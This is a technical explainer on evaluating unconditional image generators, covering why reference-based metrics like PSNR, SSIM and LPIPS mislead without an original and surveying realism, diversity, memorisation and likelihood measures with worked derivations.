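# Evaluating Unconditional Image Generators Without a Reference Image

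## Image generators and the metrics that need an original

An image generator is a computer model that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. An unconditional generator does this without a category, caption or photograph to work from. Its only input is random noise, a long list of random numbers, and each new draw of noise gives a different image. A model trained on portraits should produce faces that could pass as members of the collection, but the noise doesn't describe a particular face, and the person in the picture usually does not exist.

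Most generators belong to one of four families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns noise into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and turn the codes back into images, and generates by decoding a random code. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, and generates by starting from pure noise. A flow model learns a velocity that carries noise towards images, and generates by following it.

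The workings of a flow model show at what point the original goes missing. Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026), in *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, describe the usual recipe. During training, the program takes a real image $x$ and some noise $\epsilon$ and mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{x}_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\epsilon$$

A neural network takes the mixture and $t$ and predicts the clean image. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and $x$. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at $t=0$ and repeatedly moves it a small step towards the network's current prediction until $t=1$. Each training step has a correct answer, the real image to which the program added noise, but generation has none because it starts from noise alone.

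Other generators take instructions. A class-conditional generator receives a category label along with the noise. A text-prompted generator receives a written description, so evaluators can also check whether the picture matches the words. Much of the published evidence comes from class-conditional models of ImageNet, a labelled collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. That evidence still bears on unconditional generators, because a label such as "goldfish" matches roughly 1,300 photographs rather than a single original. Evaluators therefore assess both kinds of generator in much the same way. *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026), for instance, samples 50,000 images across all 1,000 categories and scores them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two whole sets of images and is better when lower, and with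 three other statistics. None of these four metrics requires an original for any single output.

Scores for generators that are given a label are harder to compare with scores for unconditional ones, because a label makes the task easier. On ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, Balmaseda and colleagues report an FID of 54.14 for the strongest unconditional baseline without pretrained parts, and 8.92 for their own model of the same size. Their larger model reached 5.89, or 3.47 with guidance, a sampling technique that amplifies the effect of whatever signal steers the model.

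### Three metrics that compare two images

A paired metric compares an output with its reference image, the particular original it is supposed to reproduce, and returns one number for how close they are. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) called such metrics "full-reference" in *Image Quality Assessment* and distinguished them from no-reference metrics, which work on an image alone, and reduced-reference metrics, which use only some features extracted from the original.

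The simplest paired metric is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB), so that higher is better:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an 8-bit image. Suppose the reference image has four grey pixels with values 100, 120, 140 and 160, and the output has 110, 120, 130 and 160. The errors are 10, 0, −10 and 0. Their squares add up to 200, so the MSE is 50 and the PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65{,}025/50)$, or about 31.1 dB. A PSNR 10 dB higher would mean a tenth of the MSE. Two identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

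Squared error doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage to an image. Wang and colleagues showed this by altering a photograph of a boat in five ways, tuning each alteration to an MSE of about 210, which is a PSNR of 24.9 dB. The versions with a uniform brightness shift or stretched contrast still looked good, but the blurred and heavily compressed versions looked far worse.

Their alternative was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two images one small window at a time. For a window $a$ of one image and the matching window $b$ of the other, the index has three terms:

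$$l=\frac{C_1+2\mu_a\mu_b}{C_1+\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2},\qquad c=\frac{C_2+2\sigma_a\sigma_b}{C_2+\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2},\qquad s=\frac{C_3+\sigma_{ab}}{C_3+\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

The luminance term $l$ compares the mean brightness $\mu$ of the two windows. The contrast term $c$ compares their standard deviations $\sigma$. The structure term $s$ is essentially the correlation between the windows, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. The constants only prevent division by numbers close to zero. SSIM is the product of the three terms, and the score for a whole image is the average over all windows. It reaches 1 only when the images are identical, and it can fall below zero when the pattern reverses. The boat with shifted brightness scored 0.99 and the one with stretched contrast 0.92, while the blurred and compressed versions scored about 0.70. On 344 compressed photographs that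 people had rated for quality, SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR by every criterion that Wang and colleagues applied.

The derivation of SSIM assumes that the two images are aligned and that one of them can be treated as perfect. Similarity to that image measures the quality of the other only when both conditions hold.

The third metric, LPIPS, needs an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Encoders are trained so that images with similar content get similar features. Of the three in common use, Inception-v3 learned by sorting photographs into categories, CLIP by matching pictures with captions, and DINOv2 from images without labels. Balmaseda and colleagues train their encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph and dissimilar features to different photographs. FID, like LPIPS, compares features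 instead of pixels.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. The program feeds both images through the same network and records the activity at several layers. At each layer $l$ this gives a grid of $H_l\times W_l$ positions with a feature vector at every position. The program scales each vector to unit length, weights its channels by $w_l$, and takes the squared difference between the two images. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

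$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\right\rVert_2^2$$

A low value means that the images are similar. To test such distances and to set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph together with two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Because answers vary, even a typical person would score only 73.9% against the pooled judgements. Features from networks trained only for classification scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. SSIM scored 63.1%, no better than plain squared error at 63.2%. SSIM did better in its original test, which contained only compressed images, whereas these patches also included shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. In the main test behind LPIPS, people judged how close a patch was to an original in front of them, not whether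 it looked real by itself.

### Tasks that supply an original

Paired metrics work as intended when the task provides a reference image. Compression is the clearest example, because the original photograph is still available to compare with the decompressed one. Even then, scores are most meaningful when comparing images of the same subject. Wang and colleagues show a compressed photograph of caps at 34.56 dB and one of bicycles at 33.47 dB, and the bicycles look better despite the lower score.

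Super-resolution enlarges a small image and fills in the missing detail. The result can be compared with an original when the small image was made by shrinking a larger one. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the organisers shrank photographs to a quarter of their width and height, gave the teams 100 of the small versions and kept the originals hidden. They ranked 31 entries by PSNR, and the best reached 33.73 dB. They also ranked the entries by a perceptual score that combines six metrics, four of which use no original. The same team won both rankings, but the teams in second to ninth place on the perceptual score took the bottom eight places on PSNR. The runner-up on the perceptual score came 25th on PSNR with 25.61 dB, which means its squared error was more than six times the winner's.

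The reconstruction test of an autoencoder comes closest to image generation, and it is the likeliest source of confusion. Many generators produce a compact code, which the decoder half of an autoencoder turns into a picture. Recent papers often call this autoencoder a tokenizer. Its builders test it by passing a real photograph through both halves and comparing the output with the original. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) uses PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for that comparison and FID for generated images, and *RPiAE* (2026) divides the metrics in much the same way. *CaTok* (2026) reports a PSNR of 22.53 dB and an SSIM of 0.674 for one of its models on ImageNet. These scores describe the autoencoder, so a paper about image generation can report many PSNR scores without applying PSNR to any generated image.

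A good reconstruction score also does not show how well the generator will perform. In *FeaTok* (2026), training the autoencoder to preserve an encoder's features lowered PSNR from 20.61 to 17.45 dB in one case, which roughly doubles the squared error. *FeaTok* defends the drop by arguing that generation aims at "images that look real to humans, not pixel-exact copies".

### Close to what?

A decompressed, enlarged or decoded photograph has exactly one original to compare it with, but a sample generated from noise has none. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, recommends PSNR when a reference image is available. Dong, in the Peking University lecture slides *Evaluation of Generative Models*, calls direct comparison infeasible when the ground truth is unknown. *Five Pitfalls When Assessing Synthetic Medical Images with Reference Metrics* (2024) similarly warns that,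 in medical imaging, these metrics have proved useful for reconstructed and compressed images but can easily mislead when applied directly to generative models.

Software can compute these metrics for any two images of the same size, so an evaluator could pair each sample with a random real photograph. The score would then depend on which photograph was picked, and averaging over many unrelated pairs does not fix this. Pairing each sample with the most similar training photograph is worse in one respect, because a generator that copied its training photographs would get a perfect score.

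Borji describes one way to bring a reference image back. The evaluator takes a real photograph left out of training and searches for the noise input whose output comes closest to it. The remaining error shows whether the generator can produce something like that photograph, but not what it produces from random noise.

The word "fidelity" has two meanings in this literature. *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* describes PSNR as a measure of fidelity to the original image. Borji says a good measure should favour "high fidelity samples", meaning ones that are hard to tell from real images. The unambiguous terms are "fidelity to an original" for closeness to a reference image, and "realism" for how well an image could pass as a real one.

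Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, make the same distinction, using the terms distortion and perceptual quality, and show that a program can do well on one and badly on the other. A photo restoration program that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would produce perfectly realistic output that was almost useless as a restoration. The opposite failure is common in practice. A program that minimises squared error returns the average of all the originals that could have led to the damaged image, and an average of sharp pictures is usually blurred. Blau and Michaeli proved that a trade-off between the two exists for every measure of distortion. Once a program is close to the limit, it can improve on one only by giving up some of the other. An unconditional generator has no original to match, so only realism applies to it.

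Realism alone is too weak a test, because a generator that returned the same flawless portrait every time would pass it. Evaluators therefore also assess diversity, or coverage, which is how much of the variety in the real population the generator reproduces. A generator can lack diversity because of mode collapse, in which many different noise inputs lead to the same few kinds of image, or because it skips the kinds that are hard to draw. Neither fault is visible in a single picture, so a diversity test has to look at many outputs together. Paired metrics are sometimes used for this purpose. Borji reports that one group of researchers computed a multi-scale version of SSIM between random pairs of generated images from the same category, where high similarity indicates low diversity. He says the metric was perhaps "abused", since its designers meant it for comparison with a reference image.

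Evaluators also need to know whether the images are new. A program that replayed stored training photographs at random would do well on both realism and diversity without generating anything. Producing copies or near-copies of training images is called memorisation. The traditional check compares each sample with its nearest neighbour in the training set, and a close match counts against the generator. The result depends on how the evaluator measures nearness. In an example that Borji reproduces, shifting an image by one to four pixels changed which training image was nearest by pixel distance, so a check based on pixel distance can miss a slightly shifted copy.

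## Formal argument: what a paired metric measures when the pairs are unrelated

An evaluator who pairs 50,000 generated samples with 50,000 randomly chosen photographs will get nearly the same average score on every attempt. But that average mostly reflects how close each output is to the middle of the real population, so a program that returns the same blurry picture every time scores better than a perfect generator, whose images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones.

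### One image that no generator can beat

When generated images are paired with real images at random, squared error is lowest for a generator that always outputs the average real image. Similarly, someone guessing the heights of unseen strangers minimizes squared error by guessing the average height every time. Guessing realistic heights at random gives a more lifelike list but larger errors.

Let $\Delta(x,y)$ be any paired dissimilarity, a number that is zero for identical images and larger for less similar ones. Squared error and LPIPS qualify as they stand, and SSIM qualifies once the evaluator subtracts it from 1. Let $X$ be a random real image and $Y$ a random output. Under random pairing the two are independent, so the evaluator can average in two steps. The first step holds one output $y$ fixed and averages over all real images:

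$$f(y)=\mathbb{E}_X[\Delta(X,y)]$$

This is the mean dissimilarity of $y$ to real images. The second step averages $f$ over everything the generator produces:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_Y[f(Y)]\;\ge\;\min_y f(y)$$

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. So no generator can score better than one that always outputs the image with the lowest $f$. Variety never helps, because any output that does not minimise $f$ raises the average above that minimum.

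The perfect generator can tie with the constant one only if every real image minimises $f$. Blau and Michaeli (2019) use the same function in *Rethinking Lossy Compression* and note that squared error has a unique minimiser, as does SSIM under some assumptions. A unique minimiser rules out a tie as long as real images differ from one another. Ties do occur with cruder measures. Suppose the dissimilarity is 0 for identical images and 1 for all others, and the population consists of $n$ equally common pictures. Every real picture then has $f=1-1/n$, so a perfect generator scores the same as one that always outputs the same real picture.

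### Squared error and the loss of 3 dB

For squared error the minimising image and the size of the penalty both have exact formulas. Let $\mu$ be the mean image, which is the pixel-by-pixel average of all real images, and let $V=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-\mu\rVert^2$ be the total variance of the data, summed over pixels. For any fixed output $y$,

$$\lVert X-y\rVert^2=\lVert X-\mu\rVert^2+2(X-\mu)\cdot(\mu-y)+\lVert \mu-y\rVert^2$$

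The middle term averages to zero because $X-\mu$ does, which leaves

$$f(y)=V+\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2$$

The expected squared error is lowest at $y=\mu$, where it equals $V$. The generator with the lowest error therefore always outputs the mean image, which for a collection of portraits is a blurry face. For a perfect generator, $Y$ has the same distribution as $X$, so the average of $\lVert Y-\mu\rVert^2$ is also $V$ and the expected squared error is $2V$. Doubling the squared error lowers the PSNR calculated from it by $10\log_{10}2$, or 3.01 dB.

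The same algebra gives the score of any generator. If its own mean image is $\nu$ and the total variance of its outputs is $W$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=V+W+\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2$$

The last term carries some information, since it grows if the generator's images are too dark on average. But a larger $W$ worsens the score, so of two generators with the same mean image, the less varied one scores better. The score also doesn't depend on what the variation looks like. A program that added random static with total variance $V$ to the mean image would score $2V$, the same as the perfect generator.

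In the smallest example, each image is one pixel. Half the real images are black (0) and half are white (1). A perfect generator also produces black and white equally often, so its output differs from a randomly chosen real image half the time, and its mean squared error is 0.5. A program that always outputs mid-grey (0.5) is off by 0.5 every time, so its mean squared error is $0.5^2=0.25$. With a maximum pixel value of 1, these errors give a PSNR of 6.02 dB for the grey program and 3.01 dB for the perfect generator, so the grey program scores better even though no real image is grey. A program that always outputs black has a mean squared error of 0.5, the same as the perfect generator.

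LPIPS behaves in much the same way because it is also a squared distance, taken between two lists of weighted features from all layers and positions. A perfect generator therefore scores twice the total variance of the features. The best constant image may score more than half of that, because there may be no image whose features equal the average features. The perfect generator's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than 3 dB, but the generator never scores better than the best constant image.

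Odena, Olah and Shlens (2017), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, computed MS-SSIM, the multi-scale version of SSIM, between random pairs of real ImageNet photographs from the same category. The average was 0.05, where identical images score 1. A perfect class-conditional generator, paired at random with real photographs of the right category, would also average 0.05, though a compression program with that score would be useless.

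In decision theory, a score is "improper" if some other model does better on it than the true distribution. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, found this defect in a different score that was then popular, the Parzen window estimate. It places a small bell curve around each generated sample and measures how probable real test images are under the resulting density. On handwritten digits, real training images scored 243. Theis and colleagues then grouped the training digits into 10,000 clusters, averaged each cluster, and drew samples from the averages. These samples scored 313, higher than every trained generator in the comparison. Here too averaged images beat real ones, although each average covered only one cluster.

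### The perception-distortion trade-off

The grey pixel is an extreme case of the trade-off that Blau and Michaeli proved for image restoration. In their setting, a program receives only a damaged version $Z$ of an original $X$ and outputs an estimate $\hat X$. Distortion is the average dissimilarity $\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]$ over correctly matched pairs. Perceptual quality is $d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$, a distance between the distribution of real images and the distribution of outputs. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so lower is better.

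That definition connects to a test on people. An observer sees one image, which is equally likely to be real or the program's output, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability

$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})+\tfrac12$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the distributions match, even the best observer can do no better than chance.

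The perception-distortion function gives the best perceptual quality that any program can reach with an average distortion of at most $D$:

$$P(D)=\min_{p_{\hat X|Z}} d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Blau and Michaeli prove that $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and that the curve is convex whenever $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation and many other common distances are. $P(D)$ never rises because a looser limit on distortion only adds to the permitted programs. Convexity makes the trade harshest at the ends. A program already close to the minimum distortion has to give up a lot of realism for a small further gain in accuracy, and a program that is already very realistic has to accept much more distortion for a small further gain in realism.

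No choice of $\Delta$ removes the trade-off, but some make it milder. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six paired metrics for distortion and a no-reference metric for realism. On all six plots, no program combined low distortion with high realism, but the trade-off tended to be less severe for metrics that capture similarity of content.

For squared error, they also worked out an upper limit on the extra error needed for perfect realism. Let $D_{\min}$ be the lowest squared error that any program can reach. Some program has perfectly realistic output and an error of at most $2D_{\min}$, which is again 3 dB above the minimum. It randomly draws one of the originals that could have led to the damaged image, according to their probabilities, instead of returning their average. For any given damaged image, the true original and the drawn one are then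 independent draws from the same distribution. As with the mean image, returning the average gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of that distribution, and drawing from it gives twice the variance.

### Generation as restoration with nothing to restore

In restoration, the factor of two is an upper limit, and how close a program must come to it depends on how much the damaged image shows about the original. Blau and Michaeli give formulas for a simple case where the original is a single number with variance 1 and the damage is added noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The lowest possible error is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, and the lowest error with perfectly realistic output is $2-2/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$.

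| Noise variance | Lowest error | Lowest error with perfect realism | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With modest noise, realism costs 17% more error. As the noise drowns the original, the cost climbs towards the full factor of two.

In unconditional generation, the generator's input is pure noise, which carries no information about any particular original, so every real image remains a possible answer. The average of the possible originals is the mean image, and a random draw from them is a new real image, which is what a perfect generator produces. Any generator's output is independent of the photograph that the evaluator pairs with it, so every perfectly realistic generator has exactly twice the expected squared error of the mean image. A flow model faces the same problem at the start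 of sampling. A network trained with squared error to predict a clean image from pure noise does best by predicting the mean image. The sampler can still produce a realistic image because it takes only a small step toward that prediction and then predicts again.

In the one-pixel case, the trade-off curve is a straight line. A program that outputs grey with probability $1-r$ and otherwise picks black or white at random has an expected squared error of $0.25(1+r)$ against random real pixels and a total variation distance of $1-r$ from the real distribution. No program has a smaller distance at the same error, so $P(D)=2-4D$ for errors $D$ between 0.25 and 0.5. As the error falls along this line from 0.5 to 0.375 to 0.25, the best observer's accuracy at telling generated pixels from real ones rises from 50% to 75% to 100%.

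*Rethinking Lossy Compression* reaches the same limit by reducing the number of bits that a compression program may store. With zero bits, the decoder receives no information about the original and becomes a generator. Blau and Michaeli solve the case of a source that emits zeros and ones, measuring distortion as the share of wrong symbols. If 10% of the symbols are 1s, a zero-bit decoder that always outputs 0 is wrong 10% of the time. One that matches the source distribution exactly, outputting 1 at random 10% of the time, is wrong 18% of the time.

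### Pairing each sample with its nearest training image

Random pairing fails because the photograph is unrelated to the sample. An obvious repair is to pair each sample with the most similar training image and average those distances. A blurry average no longer gets the best score automatically. In the one-pixel case, grey now scores 0.25 while the perfect generator scores 0.

But a generator that copies its training images also scores 0. Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that returns stored images at random. A program that stored a single training image and repeated it would also score 0. New photographs of the same kind of subject would score worse than either, because they would not be identical to the training images.

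Reversing the sign turns this score into the traditional check for memorisation, and Theis and colleagues tested how much a small change to the image disturbs it. The shifted images that Borji reproduces come from their experiment. They cropped each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, to its top-left 28×28 pixels. Then they moved the crop window down and to the right, one pixel at a time in each direction, to make four sets of images shifted by one to four pixels. For each shifted image they found the nearest image in the unshifted set by ordinary pixel distance. The shifted images look almost the same as the originals, but in their examples a shift of only two pixels was enough to make an unrelated image the nearest neighbour. They add that this becomes more likely with a bigger dataset, because more unrelated images might happen to be close.

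Theis and colleagues suggest using a perceptual metric to find neighbours and looking at several instead of one. This helps with shifted copies, though it doesn't help with a generator that makes new-looking images but covers only a small fraction of what is plausible, because none of its outputs has a close match.

### Subtracting the distances within each set

A repair that does work keeps the random pairs and corrects for variety. The evaluator calculates the average distance between real and generated images, doubles it, and subtracts the average distance between two real images and the average distance between two generated ones:

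$$D_E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent real images, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent outputs. Statisticians call this quantity the energy distance. The doubled term is the earlier random-pair score, with distance in place of squared distance. Subtracting the distance between generated images cancels the penalty on variety. Subtracting the distance between real images, which is the same for every generator, makes a perfect score zero. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015) stress in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* that the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, which is the property that matters most here.

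In the one-pixel case, the average absolute difference is 0.5 both between two independent real pixels and between a real pixel and any output. A perfect generator gets $2(0.5)-0.5-0.5=0$. The grey program's outputs never differ from each other, so it gets $2(0.5)-0.5-0=0.5$, as does the program that always outputs black.

This result depends on using plain distance, not squared distance. With squared distance, the grey program gets $2(0.25)-0.5-0=0$, the same as the perfect generator. In the general formula for squared error, the cross term contributes $2V+2W+2\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2$ and the terms within the sets subtract $2V$ and $2W$, leaving $2\lVert\nu-\mu\rVert^2$. The squared version therefore compares only the mean images, and the grey program scores zero because the mean of the black-and-white population is also grey.

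| One-pixel generator | Random pairs, squared | Random pairs, absolute | Nearest real pixel, squared | Energy distance, absolute | Energy distance, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white equally often (perfect) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always grey | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always black | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the energy distance with absolute differences gives the perfect generator a better score than both of the others.

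Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing*, proved that the energy distance belongs to a family that machine-learning researchers already used, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD starts from a kernel $k$, a function that says how similar two items are, and compares average similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=s_{rr}+s_{gg}-2s_{rg}$$

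Here $s_{rr}$ is the average value of $k$ for two independent real images, $s_{gg}$ for two generated ones and $s_{rg}$ for one of each. Every suitable kernel generates a distance, $\rho(a,b)=k(a,a)+k(b,b)-2k(a,b)$. Substituting this $\rho$ into the energy distance cancels the terms $k(a,a)$ and $k(b,b)$ and leaves $2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$. A kernel can also be derived from a distance. For one-pixel images, the kernel for absolute distance is the darker of the two values. The average darker value is 0.25 for two real pixels, 0.5 for two grey ones and 0.25 for one of each, so the grey program has $\mathrm{MMD}^2=0.25+0.5-0.5=0.25$. Doubling this gives the 0.5 in the table. The kernel for squared distance is the product of the two values, and its average over independent pixels depends only on their means.

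Sejdinovic and colleagues allow the distance to carry any exponent $q$ above 0 and up to 2, so squared distance is allowed, although it misses most differences. In their simulations, higher exponents were better at detecting a difference in the average along one dimension, while lower exponents were better at detecting differences in fine detail. An exponent of 1/3 almost always detected a rapid ripple on a bell curve, which the usual exponent of 1 often missed.

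With finite sets of images, the version that averages over all pairs comes out slightly above zero even when both sets are real, so an evaluator needs the score of one real set against another as a baseline. Ramdas and colleagues note that the error in estimating MMD shrinks with the number of samples at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but some defects are still hard to detect. When Sejdinovic and colleagues gave two distributions a different spread in just one dimension, their tests did poorly once there were many other dimensions, and an image has a dimension for every pixel and colour. Evaluators usually apply kernels to encoder features instead of raw pixels. These metrics also can't detect copying, because a lookup table that held the whole training set would have nearly the same distribution as real images, and its energy distance from them would be close to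 zero.

### Where paired metrics still help

The average distance between two generated images, which the energy distance subtracts, is also useful by itself as a measure of how varied the outputs are, and it can be computed with any paired metric. Odena and colleagues made the comparison of random pairs of generated images that Borji describes. Their generator was a class-conditional GAN for all 1,000 ImageNet categories at 128×128 pixels. For each category, they calculated MS-SSIM between 100 random pairs of samples. They also tracked the value during training, where a rising average is a sign that the generator is collapsing onto a few pictures.

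The average score was 0.18 for generated images and 0.05 for real ones. The least varied category of real photographs scored 0.25, and 847 of the 1,000 generated categories scored lower. Odena and colleagues conclude that 84.7% of categories show diversity comparable to real data. This standard is generous because it compares every category with the most repetitive real one, and the generated average was more than three times the real average.

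They acknowledged "abusing" the metric but defended their use of it on four grounds. Pairs with higher scores looked more similar to them. They compared only images from the same category, which is closer to the metric's normal use. The scores did not all cluster near zero, and real photographs came out as more varied than generated ones, as one would expect. The category defense doesn't apply to an unconditional generator, which has no categories. Random pairs of its outputs may show a dog and a bridge, and scores near zero are then likely whether or not the generator is any good. The method is easier to justify for a narrow subject such as aligned portraits.

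Borji objects that MS-SSIM reliably detects large-scale collapse but misses smaller losses, such as a narrower range of colours or textures, and that it never compares the samples with the training set. The second problem is more serious because random static is extremely varied, so a diversity score can be high because the images are bad. In Odena and colleagues' results, an image classifier assigned samples to the right category no more than 1% of the time in about a fifth of the categories that counted as varied.

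More recent work uses LPIPS in the same way. *AtteConDA* (2026) draws random pairs from the generated set, reports both the average LPIPS and the average of 1 minus MS-SSIM, and treats larger values as better for both. Larger values are better only up to the variety of real images, which a generator can exceed. *Spectral Amplitude Purification in Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to text-prompted models, generating four images for each of 128 prompts and averaging LPIPS over all six pairs per prompt. It also warns against comparing absolute values across base models, because they work at different resolutions.

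*Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares pairs of images that unconditional models generate from opposite noise inputs with pairs generated from independent ones. The opposite-noise pairs were more varied by both SSIM and LPIPS on all three unconditional datasets, but the size of the improvement differed widely between the two metrics. It was 89% by SSIM and 7% by LPIPS on CIFAR-10, and 37% and 15% on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. One likely reason is that SSIM between unrelated images is already close to zero, so a small absolute change is a large percentage change. A percentage gain in diversity is therefore hard to interpret without the raw scores and the score for real pairs.

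Paired metrics can also help find duplicates among the samples. Borji describes a test by Arora and Zhang that relies on the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The evaluator generates a batch of images, automatically selects the 20 most similar pairs, and checks those by eye. If batches of a certain size contain a duplicate about half the time, the number of distinct images the generator can make is roughly the square of the batch size. Two GANs trained on celebrity faces reached this rate with batches of about 400, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces.

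Checking for copied training images is the closest that evaluating an unconditional generator comes to a proper paired comparison, because the evaluator is asking whether an output reproduces a particular candidate original. New real photographs also resemble some training images, so the samples' distances to their nearest training images need to be compared with the same distances for real photographs that the generator never saw. Samples that are consistently closer to the training images than those photographs are probably copies or near-copies.

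## Formal argument: what realism can mean without an original

A portrait generated from noise has no original to match, but it should still look like it belongs to the population of real portraits. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) treats such a population as a probability distribution $P$ and calls an image realistic if it is a plausible draw from $P$. Realism therefore depends on the population. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic in a collection of digits but unrealistic as a holiday photograph. Plausibility is harder to define. Researchers have tried measuring the probabilities that a model gives to real images, the probability of each generated image, and the distance between the distribution of outputs and $P$.

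### Likelihood

Some generators can also calculate a probability for any image. An evaluator can score such a model by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to real photographs outside its training set. This average is the log-likelihood, and higher is better. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms. In bits, with the sign reversed, it is also the average file size that a lossless compressor built on the model would produce.

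If $Q$ is the model's distribution, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}[\log Q(X)]=-H(P)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable real images are and is the same for every model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise, so the true distribution always gets the best score. Squared error against random photographs instead favors a blurry average. Because pixel values are whole numbers, a continuous model could raise its score without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of probability density on them. Evaluators must add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value to prevent this.

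A model with the best possible log-likelihood produces perfect samples. Theis and colleagues show that the connection breaks down for models that are merely good or bad. Their lookup table stores $N$ training images $x_n$, picks one at random, and adds noise too faint to see:

$$q(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I)$$

The samples look realistic because they are real photographs with invisible noise. But a new photograph is not close to any stored one, so the model gives it a very low probability. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 numbers (32×32 pixels in three colours, as in CIFAR-10), the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a new photograph typically differs from the closest stored one by 20 levels per number. The new photograph's log-likelihood is then at most about −617,000 nats. A model that produces pure static, by giving all 256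 levels equal probability everywhere, scores higher, at about −17,000 nats.

The opposite failure needs only a mixture. With probability 1% the program draws from a good model $p$, and otherwise it draws from a terrible one $q$, such as static:

$$\log\,[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)]\;\ge\;\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The samples are static 99% of the time, but the log-likelihood falls by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats. This is small compared with the differences between CIFAR-10 models, which can be thousands of nats. Theis and colleagues then replace the static with the lookup table. The new mixture produces convincing images at least 99% of the time and again loses at most 4.61 nats, so we can infer very little from a log-likelihood about what the samples look like.

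Log-likelihood is still a useful measure for models meant for compression or image repair. Suppose half of a photograph is missing and the mixture of the good model and static has to fill it in. The visible half is far more probable under the good model than under static, so Bayes' rule puts almost all the weight on the good model, and the prediction is nearly as good as the good model's alone.

These constructions are artificial, and real models don't always separate the two qualities so sharply. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and others in which models with higher likelihoods also fooled people more often. But the experiment used only small image patches and models trained to minimise KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) finds that diffusion models with better log-likelihood often have slightly worse FID. Among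 models with similar likelihoods, its own had both the best likelihood and the lowest FID, so the two can improve together.

GANs don't give probabilities, so evaluators turned to the Parzen window estimate. On this estimate, averaged digits scored 313 and real digits scored only 243. In the same table, a GAN scored 225, and a generator that works through an autoencoder scored 282, also above real digits. The true log-likelihood of the program that returns averaged digits is minus infinity, because it can produce only 10,000 fixed images and gives every other image zero probability. Using more samples doesn't fix the estimate. Theis and colleagues tested it on a simple bell-curve model of 6×6-pixel patches, whose true likelihood they could calculate, and it was still far off with a very large number of samples.

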